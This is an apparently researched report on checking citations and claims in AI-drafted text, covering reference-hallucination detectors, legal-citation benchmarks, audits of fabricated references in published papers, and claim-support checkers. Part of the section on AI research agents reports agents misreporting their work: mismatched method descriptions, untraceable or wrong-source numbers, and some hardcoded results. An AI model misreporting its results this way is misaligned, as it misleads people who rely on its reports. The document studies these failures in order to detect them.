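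#### Why searching made the false alarms worse

GPT-5.1 flagged more correct references when it could search databases than when it relied on memory. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, but no database is complete, so a real paper is often missing from at least one.

Kim and colleagues isolated this effect by searching three databases for every title and changing only the rule for combining the results.

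| Rule | Faulty references caught | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Flagging a reference only when no database has the work removes most of the false alarms but also misses most of the faulty references, because many of them have the title of a real paper. The remedy is to also flag a reference when a database record contradicts the citation. The program bibtex-updater, which one of the researchers wrote, does both.

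#### The two-stage design

Kim and colleagues combined the two kinds of tool to catch more errors without a language model's false alarms. First, bibtex-updater checks every reference and sends an AI agent only those it can neither confirm nor refute. The agent runs up to five searches on each, and the system flags any that remain unresolved. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the system caught 99 percent of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of the correct ones, the best result in the test.

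The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside their list of error types, so the program's checks partly mirror the test. They treat its results as an upper limit and leave them out of the ranking. The program seems to do more than match their labels, because it accepted 40 of the 52 real papers that they discovered they had wrongly labelled as faulty.

The agent contributed very little to the best result. It cleared only 2 of the 237 references passed to it, so flagging all 237 without another search would have worked almost as well. It was more useful on biomedical references, where bibtex-updater left about 71 percent of the correct ones undecided. The agent settled all of these, but the share of correct references flagged rose from 11.2 to 18.9 percent. A hospital would probably need the agent more than a machine learning conference would.

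#### One correct flag in six

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 references and 2 percent of them, or 200, are faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 95 of these and also flag 490 correct references, so about one in six flagged references would be faulty. That was the best ratio of any tool the researchers had not built themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 181 but flag about 1,500 correct references. Compared with Gemini, it would produce about 13 more flags to investigate for each additional faulty reference it caught.

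That may be worthwhile for a court filing, where one invented case can lead to a fine. A conference with thousands of submissions and volunteer reviewers may prefer the tool that misses more invented citations.

### Legal citations and LePhantomCite

Lawyers cite a case by its name and its volume and page in a published series of decisions, often adding the exact page that supports the point. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, introduces LePhantomCite, a test of how well AI catches errors in such citations. It has 1,300 excerpts, most from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI. The researchers inserted five types of error. The table gives the share of each type that GPT-5 caught when it could search legal databases and the web.

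| Error | Caught by GPT-5 with searches |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The volume and page belong to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case is real but does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page within the case is wrong | 18.2% |

With searches, GPT-5 caught 82.8 percent of the errors overall, nearly 20 percentage points more than without them. It also found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers, including a volume number of 216 that should have been 276. Before using the system to screen every filing, a court would also need to know how many correct citations it flags.

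The agent scored low on page numbers mainly because free databases often leave out the official ones, so it had nothing to check them against. An organisation that requires page citations should first make sure that its reviewers and software have access to the pages. Liu and colleagues recommend that courts publish all opinions free in an official format. Canada already has a free national database, CanLII, but it does not allow automated access, so an AI agent cannot use it to check citations.

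### Fabricated references in published research

Two audits led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University show how many fabricated references get through peer review. The first, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covered 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software retrieved the record for each reference's identifier, compared it with the cited details, and filtered the mismatches in several steps. It then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted a work as fabricated if none of them listed it, and as a reference error if it existed under a different identifier.

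The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In the worst example, a 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

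The system's precision was 91 percent, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it identified as fabricated really were. But according to Practical Neurology, the researchers did not estimate its recall, the share of all fabricated references that it found. It probably missed many, because it checked only 97.1 million of the papers' 126 million references and left out those without a PubMed identifier, which invented works are especially likely to lack. Google Scholar's "[CITATION]" records could also have made some invented works look real.

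Tay cites an audit by Zhao and colleagues of 111 million references in papers on four research archives, including the one that Topaz's team used. Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. The two audits differ in coverage and method, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large for 4,046 to be close to a full count.

Topaz's team published a second audit in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), covering 500,000 papers outside medicine, in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that software checked the 21.6 million references with a DOI and classified 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as fabricated. Two experts reviewed a random 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8 percent were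 fabricated. The share of papers affected rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. Physics had the highest rate and chemistry the lowest.

Neither audit shows that AI wrote the references. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) makes this point about the PNAS study, and the medical team also mentions misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. AI is still a likely cause of much of the increase, since the sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with chatbots would have started to appear.

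#### The base rate in drafts and in published papers

The audits suggest that the base rate in published research is far below 2 percent. They found about one fabricated reference in 24,000 in medicine and one in 19,000 in the other sciences. Even if the true rates are 30 times higher, fewer than 0.2 percent of references are fabricated. A tool that flagged 5 percent of correct references would have flagged nearly 5 million of them in the medical audit alone, which is why the researchers needed so many filters.

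Unchecked AI drafts have much higher rates of faulty references. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models, and 6.57 percent of GPT-5.1's citations were hallucinated. Business News This Week reports that 26 language models fabricated 55 percent of the medical references that Topaz's team asked them for. If 30 percent of references were faulty, about 72 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be right, compared with 11 percent if 2 percent were faulty. The same tool could therefore work well for a hospital checking its own drafts and badly for a journal screening its archive.

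### Whether a real work with wrong details is fabricated

The WebVoyager citation has a real title, placeholder authors and the wrong identifier. GPTZero lists it as a verified hallucination. The machine learning conference ICML would not count it as one, because its 2026 instructions use the term only for references with no document of a similar title. ICLR, another machine learning conference, also counts references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information" as hallucinations. ACL, a conference on language technology, does not define the term, according to Kim and colleagues.

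The definition affects which tool scores best. In four of HALLMARK's 14 types, the citation refers to a real work but gives the wrong venue, an incomplete author list or a similar error. The researchers scored 20 versions of the tools under three definitions, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Treatment of the four types | Two-stage design | bibtex-updater alone |
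|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors the tool should flag | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Leave them out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count a flag on them as a false accusation | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The two-stage design leads under the first two definitions but falls behind under the third, because it flags nearly all citations that give wrong details for a real work. Sixteen of the 20 versions changed rank between the first and third definitions.

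ICML's rule would exclude more than these four types. Kim and colleagues treat the other ten as citations to works that do not exist, but one of those types pairs a real title with another paper's authors, and another changes a word or two of a real title. A reader could find the work in either case. Reclassifying these types too might change the rankings again.

Both definitions are useful. An editor preparing a paper for publication wants to know about every wrong detail, whereas a conference deciding whether to reject a paper needs evidence of something worse than carelessness. People made mistakes in references long before chatbots. According to CIDRAP, systematic reviews have found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals. Tools should therefore report "work not found" and "details do not match" as separate results. A reference with placeholder authors deserves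 a closer look even when the title is real, because anyone who had opened the paper would have seen the authors' names.

### Penalties for fabricated references

Conferences can now reject a paper for its references alone. ICLR screened its 2026 submissions with an automated checker and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references without a full review, though it reported that the checker had a significant rate of false alarms. ACL also lists hallucinated references as grounds for rejection without a full review. The preprint server arXiv has threatened a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including hallucinated sources, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

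Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* (2026) describes a government-funded study of China's space industry with errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. One cited source was a Chinese policy document on eye health. The journal retracted the study, and the researcher received a three-year ban on journal publications.

Experts disagree about whether one fabricated reference is enough to retract a paper. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that it is, because authors are responsible for the whole paper and retraction would make others more careful. David Resnik, who studies research integrity, thinks retraction should depend on how much the results rely on the reference. Topaz agrees and favours a correction when one or two fabricated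 references are incidental to the findings, because many are probably honest mistakes.

Resnik and Topaz's rule is better for correcting the scientific record, since readers mainly need to know whether the findings still stand. Bauchner and Rivara's argument is stronger for submissions, where rejecting a paper doesn't remove valid results from the literature. Repeated fabrication also deserves a harsher response than a single case. In the PNAS audit, 27 of the 619 affected papers together contained more than a third of the fabricated references.

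An automated flag alone should not lead to a penalty. At a 2 percent base rate, a conference that acted on every flag from Gemini 2.5 Pro would be wrong five times out of six. Kim and colleagues point out that a flag is an accusation against a named author, and recommend using it only as a reason for a person to check.

### Whether the drafting model had the source

A model can cite a real work correctly without having access to its text. The reference may have been common in its training data, or the model may have found only a summary. Its description of the work could still be right, but nobody can trace it to a passage the model was given.

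To check that each cited work was available to the model, software keeps a log of every document that the user supplied or the model retrieved, and compares each citation with the log. If the software builds the reference list from a registry of retrieved works, this check is automatic. If a cited work is not in the log, the author can get a copy and have the model redraft the sentence from it, or remove the citation.

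The log should record the edition, since a guideline's advice can change between editions. It should also record how much of the work the model received. If the hospital's model had only the abstract of the drug X study, the hospital should not accept any claim about side effects until the model or a reviewer has the whole paper, because an abstract may omit side effects that the full paper reports.

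Liu and colleagues note that many American court opinions are available only through commercial databases. Someone without a lawyer could therefore file a correct citation to a real case that neither they nor their chatbot could open.

Even a complete log shows only that the model had access to the cited work, and the model may still have written the sentence from memory. Requiring the citation to point to a specific passage helps because a reviewer then knows where to look for the claim. In the original hospital briefing, the guideline sentence could correctly cite a real guideline that the manager had supplied in full. It would pass the checks on existence, details and availability, but the wording "should be offered" would still be wrong.

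## Checking that the source supports the claim

Once a citation leads to the right passage, somebody has to compare the passage's meaning with that of the sentence citing it.

### The "according to" test

The standard definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if the drafting system points to a passage and an ordinary reader would agree with a sentence of this form:

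According to [the passage], [the statement].

A statement *s* made at time *t* is attributable to a passage *P* if a generic reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence, interpreting *s* as of time *t*. The time matters for statements such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which a passage dating his death to 2001 supports today but would not have supported in 2010.

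A passage supports what it implies as well as what it states. In one of their examples, a passage gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The passage supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although it never gives his age. Similarly, the drug X study supports "the readmission rate was 6 percentage points lower among treated patients", because a reader can subtract 18 from 24.

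Some inferences need knowledge from outside the passage. For example, a passage might give the running times of three films, which add up to 558 minutes. It supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy is 558 minutes long only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. Careful readers can disagree about whether a passage supports such a claim, so an organisation should decide in advance how much background knowledge its reviewers may assume.

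The test does not cover the quality of the source. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) check separately whether a claim has a citation, whether the cited evidence supports it, and whether the source was the right one to rely on when sources conflict. A cited sentence copied correctly from an outdated edition of the guideline is fully supported, but the hospital should not act on it.

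### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned the test into two scores for a whole text.

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that contribute to a supported statement ÷ all citations

For recall, all the citations on a statement count together. For precision, a citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement on its own and the other citations still support the statement without it. Citations on an unsupported statement all score zero.

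| Statement | Citations | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study was observational and had 412 patients. | Study, methods (gives the design); study, results (gives the number) | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The guideline says that drug X "may be considered" for over-65s. | Guideline, paragraph 4.2; study, results | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| No serious side effects occurred. | Study, results | No | 0 of 1 |

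Recall here is 2 out of 3, or 67 percent, and precision is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. Gao and colleagues prioritize recall because readers cannot rely on a text with low recall, while low precision mostly wastes their time.

The precision formula handles partial support badly. Suppose the first statement also cited the study's abstract, which gives both the design and the number. The other two citations would then count as irrelevant, although each confirms half of the statement.

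A system can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying a passage and citing it, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. An organisation that sets targets for these scores therefore needs to measure separately whether the text is useful.

The same experiments are a good reason to require citations during drafting instead of adding them afterwards. When the 2023 version of ChatGPT answered factual questions from supplied passages, its citation recall was 73.6 percent. When it answered from memory and software then attached the closest passage to each sentence, recall was 26.7 percent, although the answers contained nearly as many of the right facts. The model is long out of date, but the problem is not specific to it, because a sentence written from memory may have no matching passage.

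### How checkers work

The oldest kind of checker still in common use is an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, to predict whether the cited passages together implied the statement.

Developers later trained small models on artificial pairs of documents and claims, some supported and some not. According to Hobbs and Hinson, *MiniCheck* showed that such a model could match GPT-4 at this task. In 2026 several companies released decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. The user picks a cut-off, often 0.5, and the checker accepts any claim that scores above it.

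A general-purpose model can also judge whether a source supports a claim. A hospital can instruct it to ignore outside knowledge, give reasons, and sort failures by type, but it may not do any of this correctly.

Finally, several checkers can work as a panel. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a panel of ten small open models that scored about 2.9 points below a leading model at about one sixty-fourth of the price. Another design uses a cheap checker first and passes a claim to an expensive one only when the first result is uncertain. In a test on 495 claims, this design changed the cost more than the accuracy.

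GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's own system, uses a fixed rule to combine the answers from a panel of models. Each claim starts at even odds, and each answer can multiply the odds by no more than a set limit. The company keeps the real limits secret, but if the limit were 4, one confident model could raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent, and two could raise them to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. The system counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree on it.

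### LLM-AggreFact and what its average hides

The main public test of checkers is LLM-AggreFact, with 29,320 claims in eleven datasets. Each claim comes with a source document and a human judgement of whether the document supports it. The score is balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally:

balanced accuracy = 100% − (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate) ÷ 2

A checker that guesses scores 50 percent. As of 15 November 2026, the best published system was Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max at 79.45 percent, followed by Cloudflare's Clef at 79.0. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51 for GauntletScore, but they treat it as level with the leader because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 78.47 to 80.53. The top five published systems are within about one point of each other, so their order means little.

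Outsiders cannot rerun GauntletScore because Hobbs and Hinson's company, which sells it, keeps its code and the identities of its models secret. However, Hobbs and Hinson froze the system before the test, ran every test claim once, and published all the verdicts so that anyone can recalculate the score.

GauntletScore's most useful result is a comparison of the types of error made by three commercial models used as checkers. The earlier estimate of a 33 percent false acceptance rate is based on models A and B. Model C is a general-purpose model from a leading developer. The table covers a sample of 2,992 claims, and its last two columns apply each checker's error rates to a document with 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported.

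| Checker | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Unsupported claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 80.0% | 22.5% | 17.5% | 23 | 158 |
| Model C alone | 79.6% | 20.5% | 20.3% | 21 | 183 |
| Model A alone | 78.7% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 32 | 95 |
| Model B alone | 77.8% | 33.4% | 11.0% | 33 | 99 |

GauntletScore and model C have almost the same balanced accuracy, but GauntletScore would raise 25 fewer false alarms and miss about two more unsupported claims. Model A's balanced accuracy is only slightly lower, but it would miss about 12 more unsupported claims than model C and raise about half as many false alarms. A hospital checking drug doses should prefer model C, while an office with one reviewer and hundreds of low-risk documents might reasonably choose model A.

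Accuracy also varies around the average depending on the kind of text. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to expert-written questions, the leading published systems score between 59.0 and 60.6 percent, not far above guessing. Most of them score about 88 or 89 percent on another set of long answers. An organisation should therefore test a checker on its own documents before buying it.

GauntletScore had its largest lead on long news articles with summaries of several sentences. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for model A. Of the 15 claims that only GauntletScore judged correctly, 8 depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time to isolate a wrong detail. But on claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted 71 percent of the supported claims, compared with 88 percent for model A. In a sample of its errors there, most of the claims were fair paraphrases or had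 a trivial detail missing.

### Numbers from the wrong source

General benchmarks provide little evidence about misattributed numbers, which can look completely normal. The best evidence comes from an October 2026 study in which Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined papers written by AI research agents. The papers came from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. A model had judged the integrity of the 135 submissions and passed only 21.

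Few of the failures looked like cheating. The method description did not match the code in 52 percent of the judge's checks on that point, and reported numbers could not be traced in 38 percent. Results written directly into the code, a sign of deliberate fakery, appeared in only 1 percent. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

The benchmark published the agents' working files, so the researchers could look up where individual numbers came from. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 results. Of these, 158 were traceable to the right source and 53 were not.

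Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other 6 were missing from the files, but the agent may not have invented them, because an agent can calculate a value without saving it or quote one from earlier research. The sample included extra numbers that the researchers' own checker had certified. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81 percent of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

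| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline method |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

#### Why finding the number proves little

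Searching the result files for a reported number is an obvious check but a weak one, because the files contain so many values that almost any short number will turn up somewhere. When the researchers made real numbers certainly wrong by changing the last decimal place by 7, about 87 percent still matched something in the files. One reported result, 0.1000, matched 24 entries, and the entry most similar in wording was a configuration setting.

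Their checker therefore compares the words around the number as well. It uses fixed rules and no language model.

1. It extracts each number in the paper with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
3. It scores how well the words attached to each entry match the words in the paper.
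4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same context.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy.

If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| ÷ (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

If the paper has 9 relevant words around the number, the entry has 4, and they share 3, there are 10 different words in total, so the score is 3 ÷ (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The decoys guard against coincidental matches. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002. If a decoy matches an entry as well as the real number does, the real number's match isn't evidence of a real connection.

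The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide and evidence that the human labellers used. The table compares the methods on the 211 results.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted | Altered numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 100% | 94% | 87.4% |
| Context score only | 60% | 15% | 18.9% |
| Context score and decoys | 49% | 13% | 1.3% |
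| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% | Not tested |

The full rule-based checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92 percent) were traceable. It rarely certifies a wrong number, but it leaves most of a paper's numbers undecided. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. All 19 were real values from the wrong source, the same kind of error as the 18 percent in the hospital briefing.

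The two methods work better together. Among numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 passed both methods, and 51 of those were traceable. A hospital could accept numbers that pass both and send the rest to a reviewer. It should not delete the rest, because most of the numbers that the rule-based checker failed to certify were traceable.

#### Headline numbers and all the others

The researchers also ran the rule-based checker on 99 of the submissions. On average it certified 76 percent of the numbers from OpenAI's Astra 6 and 63 percent from another OpenAI agent, compared with 8 to 17 percent for the other seven agents. These figures understate how many numbers are traceable, but the checker recognised traceable numbers from different agents about equally well, so the gap is probably real.

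As an agent, Claude Opus 5.5 received one of the highest integrity scores from the benchmark's judge, yet the checker certified only 14 percent of its numbers. The judge applied only about 2.4 number checks to each submission. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the agent reported its headline numbers correctly but that many of the others were harder to trace, though they have not confirmed this. Someone who checks only the numbers in an executive summary would likewise miss any hard-to-trace numbers in the rest of the document.

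These findings all come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, and both labellers belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94 percent of the numbers that both labelled. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, 5 labels changed, all to "wrong source". The study may therefore have undercounted misattributed numbers.

### Exact quotations that support only part of a claim

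Quoting the source beside each claim is the closest equivalent in prose to tracing a number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well this works for clinical advice. They gave fourteen models 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received the relevant guideline sections and had to attach a short, exact quotation to every clinical claim.

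Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, ignoring differences in formatting. A model then judged whether the quotations alone established every point in the claim (strict support) or at least one (lenient support). Among claims with an exact quotation, the rate of strict support ranged from 33.8 to 79.0 percent and the rate of lenient support from 83.1 to 100 percent.

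The table shows some of the models. Percentages are of all claims, including those without a quotation. The third column also counts claims whose missing evidence was elsewhere in the sections the model received. The last column comes from a second run, in which the models were instructed to quote text that supports every point.

| Model | Exact quotation attached | Quotation fully supports the claim | Missing evidence added | Full support with the new instruction |
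|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% | 30.9% |

For most of the 63 percent of claims that failed the strict test, Claude Opus 5 had the evidence but quoted too little of it, partly because the original instruction asked for short quotations. Its low strict rate therefore does not mean that all those claims were wrong. The new instruction raised the strict rate for all fourteen models, by an average of 11 points, while making quotations only about 27 percent longer. The wording is easy to change, so any organisation that requires quotations should ask for ones that fully support the claim.

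Long claims are also harder to support. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59 percent of its claims with fewer than 25 words, compared with 28 percent of those with 35 words or more. Length does not explain the whole difference between models, because GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 5 at every length.

Zhang and colleagues sort the failures into four types. The last column gives the combined results for all fourteen models, which had 3,145 such failures in total.

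| Type | Definition | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | The claim makes a point that the quotation does not mention. | The claim says to start aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation gives only the dose and the purpose. | 87% |
| Greater strength | The claim makes a recommendation or finding more forceful or certain. | "May consider" becomes "should". | 9% |
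| Wider scope | The claim covers more people than the quotation does. | Advice for patients with diabetes becomes advice for all patients. | 4% |
| Causal upgrade | The claim turns an association into a cause. | "Is associated with" becomes "leads to". | 0.4% |

Causal upgrades are rare here, probably because guidelines mostly make recommendations and seldom describe associations. They should be more common in summaries of observational studies. A hospital can often fix added content by using a longer quotation, but no quotation from the guideline can justify turning "may" into "should".

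The results depend on which model did the judging. Two of the researchers checked 70 of its verdicts by hand, and one agreed with 91 percent of them and the other with 89 percent. With a different, stricter model as the judge, the strict rate for GPT-5.4 was 64 percent instead of 77, so any single error rate is uncertain.

### Units and scale

A claim can also have the right digits and the wrong unit. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a compound that blocks a protein at 12 nM (nanomoles per litre), which a summary changes to 12 mg/mL. Converting between these units requires the compound's molecular weight, because nM measures the number of molecules in a volume and mg/mL measures their mass. In a scale error, the unit is right but the value is wrong by a factor of ten or more, as when a conversion rate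 of 92 percent becomes 9.2 percent.

Zhang tested checkers on 1,500 summaries of scientific sentences. The checkers had to decide whether each summary was correct and, if not, what kind of error it contained. Scores run from 0 to 1, and both missed errors and false alarms lower them.

| Checker | Scale errors | Unit errors | Average over five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.000 | 0.337 | 0.295 |
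| Best of the other five ready-made neural checkers | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.275 |
| Rules with a unit converter | 0.708 | 0.548 | 0.385 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.973 |

All six ready-made checkers scored zero on scale errors. This may be partly because of the test, since most such checkers only label claims supported or unsupported and were not built to name an error, so a zero does not prove that they would accept every misplaced decimal point. But simple arithmetic did better than all six, and large general models did far better still, so a small checker should not be the only protection against an error in a drug dose.

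The opposite mistake is to reject a correct conversion. Zhang trained a small model on the benchmark, and its average score rose to 0.899. But the model accepted only 36.5 percent of correct summaries with conversions such as 95 °C to 368.15 K. It usually mistook the converted value for a scale error. Adding converted examples to the training data raised the acceptance rate to 98.2 percent.

Rules that compare numbers have a similar weakness. GauntletScore's rule for matching a claim's numbers to its source caught 29 unsupported claims on LLM-AggreFact but also rejected 107 supported ones. The safest approach for a hospital is to have software convert all quantities to the same unit before comparing them and send any mismatch to a reviewer.

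Language models wrote and labelled Zhang's test sentences. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 94 percent of them. The differences between the small checkers and the large models are much too big for mislabelled sentences to explain, but the small gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 may not be a real difference.

### Verdicts on the hospital briefing

The first four sentences of the original briefing all fail the "according to" test.

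| Sentence | What the source supports | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A study of 412 patients found that drug X cut readmissions by 18 percent. | 412 patients; a readmission rate of 18 percent among treated patients | Number from the wrong source |
| 2. Drug X prevents readmissions. | A lower readmission rate among treated patients | Causal upgrade |
| 3. The national guideline says that drug X "should be offered" to over-65s. | Drug X "may be considered" for over-65s | Greater strength |
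| 4. No serious side effects occurred. | Nothing about side effects | Added content |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker would probably not certify the 18 percent in sentence 1, but this would be partly luck. One of its decoys for 18 is 24, which happens to be the readmission rate among untreated patients. The two rates would have almost the same labels in a results table, so the decoy would score as well as 18. If the untreated rate had been 25 percent, no decoy would have matched it, and the checker might have certified the error.

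A model judge's verdict on sentence 1 depends on what the draft quotes. If it quotes only the number of patients and the rate among treated patients, a judge using the lenient standard could accept the sentence because the study did have 412 patients. Quoting both rates lets the judge calculate the real difference, which contradicts the sentence.

The failure type for sentence 2 also depends on the quotation. Under Zhang and colleagues' instructions, the judge can use the label "causal upgrade" only if the quoted text describes an association. If the draft quotes only two readmission rates, the judge should label the causal claim as added content. Sentence 2 is unsupported either way, but a reviewer who searches the results for causal upgrades would miss it.

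The error in sentence 3 is the easiest to catch, because a simple text search can reveal a false quotation. If the draft had paraphrased the guideline, a search would not help, and a checker would have to recognise that "should" is stronger than "may".

A checker that accepts any statement the source does not contradict will accept sentence 4. Before using a checker, the hospital can test for this flaw by adding a few invented statements about topics the source never mentions.

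## Removing or correcting unsupported claims

When a claim fails a check, an organisation can delete it, weaken it until the source supports it, find a better source, or send the claim to a person. Each response suits a different sentence of the original hospital briefing.

| Response | Sentence | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Drug X prevents readmissions. | The sentence disappears. | The remaining text may mislead. |
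| Weaken | The national guideline says that drug X "should be offered" to over-65s. | The wording becomes "may be considered". | A correct claim may lose useful detail. |
| Find a better source | No serious side effects occurred. | Someone looks for a safety study of drug X. | The search may stop at the first source that agrees. |
| Send to a person | The hospital should adopt drug X. | A clinician writes the recommendation. | The decision takes expert time. |

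### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

A failed check means only that the checker did not find support in the evidence it had. The support may be in another document or edition, or the checker may have misread the passage.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, then compared each claim with passages from four European heart disease guidelines and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. The researchers examined by hand all 606 refuted verdicts from the first round of checking.

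| What the claim turned out to be | Refuted verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted by the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, with no direct contradiction in the guideline | 50 | 8% |
| Taken from a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

"Refuted" is a stronger verdict than "not verified", but it was right less than half the time. A better checker would help only partly. When GPT-5.4 checked the same claims against the same passages, it also marked 113 of the 235 claims that were consistent with the guideline as "refuted".

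Checkers also miss support that exists. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts reports on startups for a British investment fund and labels the evidence for topics such as a company's market and finances. Of 32 topics that the system labelled as having no outside support, reviewers found support for 7 in sources it had missed.

The hospital's software should therefore report "the source contradicts this" separately from "the sources do not mention this". A source that contradicts a claim usually contains the correct wording, as in the guideline sentence. If no source mentions the claim, the hospital has to search further or leave it out.

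### When deletion makes a document worse

Deletion is the simplest response, but it can make a document more misleading. Suppose the hospital's next draft makes these four claims.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In an observational study of 412 patients, the readmission rate was 18 percent among those who took drug X and 24 percent among those who did not. | Supported | The study gives both rates. |
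| The treated patients may have been healthier to begin with. | Failed | The study does not discuss this. |
| The guideline says that drug X "may be considered" for over-65s. | Supported | Paragraph 4.2 has this wording. |
| The guideline advises against drug X for patients with kidney disease. | Failed | The draft cites paragraph 4.2, but the advice is in paragraph 4.6. |

If software deletes both failed claims, the share of supported claims rises from 50 to 100 percent. But the managers lose their main reason to doubt the comparison, and a doctor could give the drug to a patient with kidney disease. Neither claim was false. The claim about kidney disease needed a different paragraph number in its citation, and a statistician's standard warning about observational studies could have replaced the other.

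#### Deleting, substituting and rewriting compared

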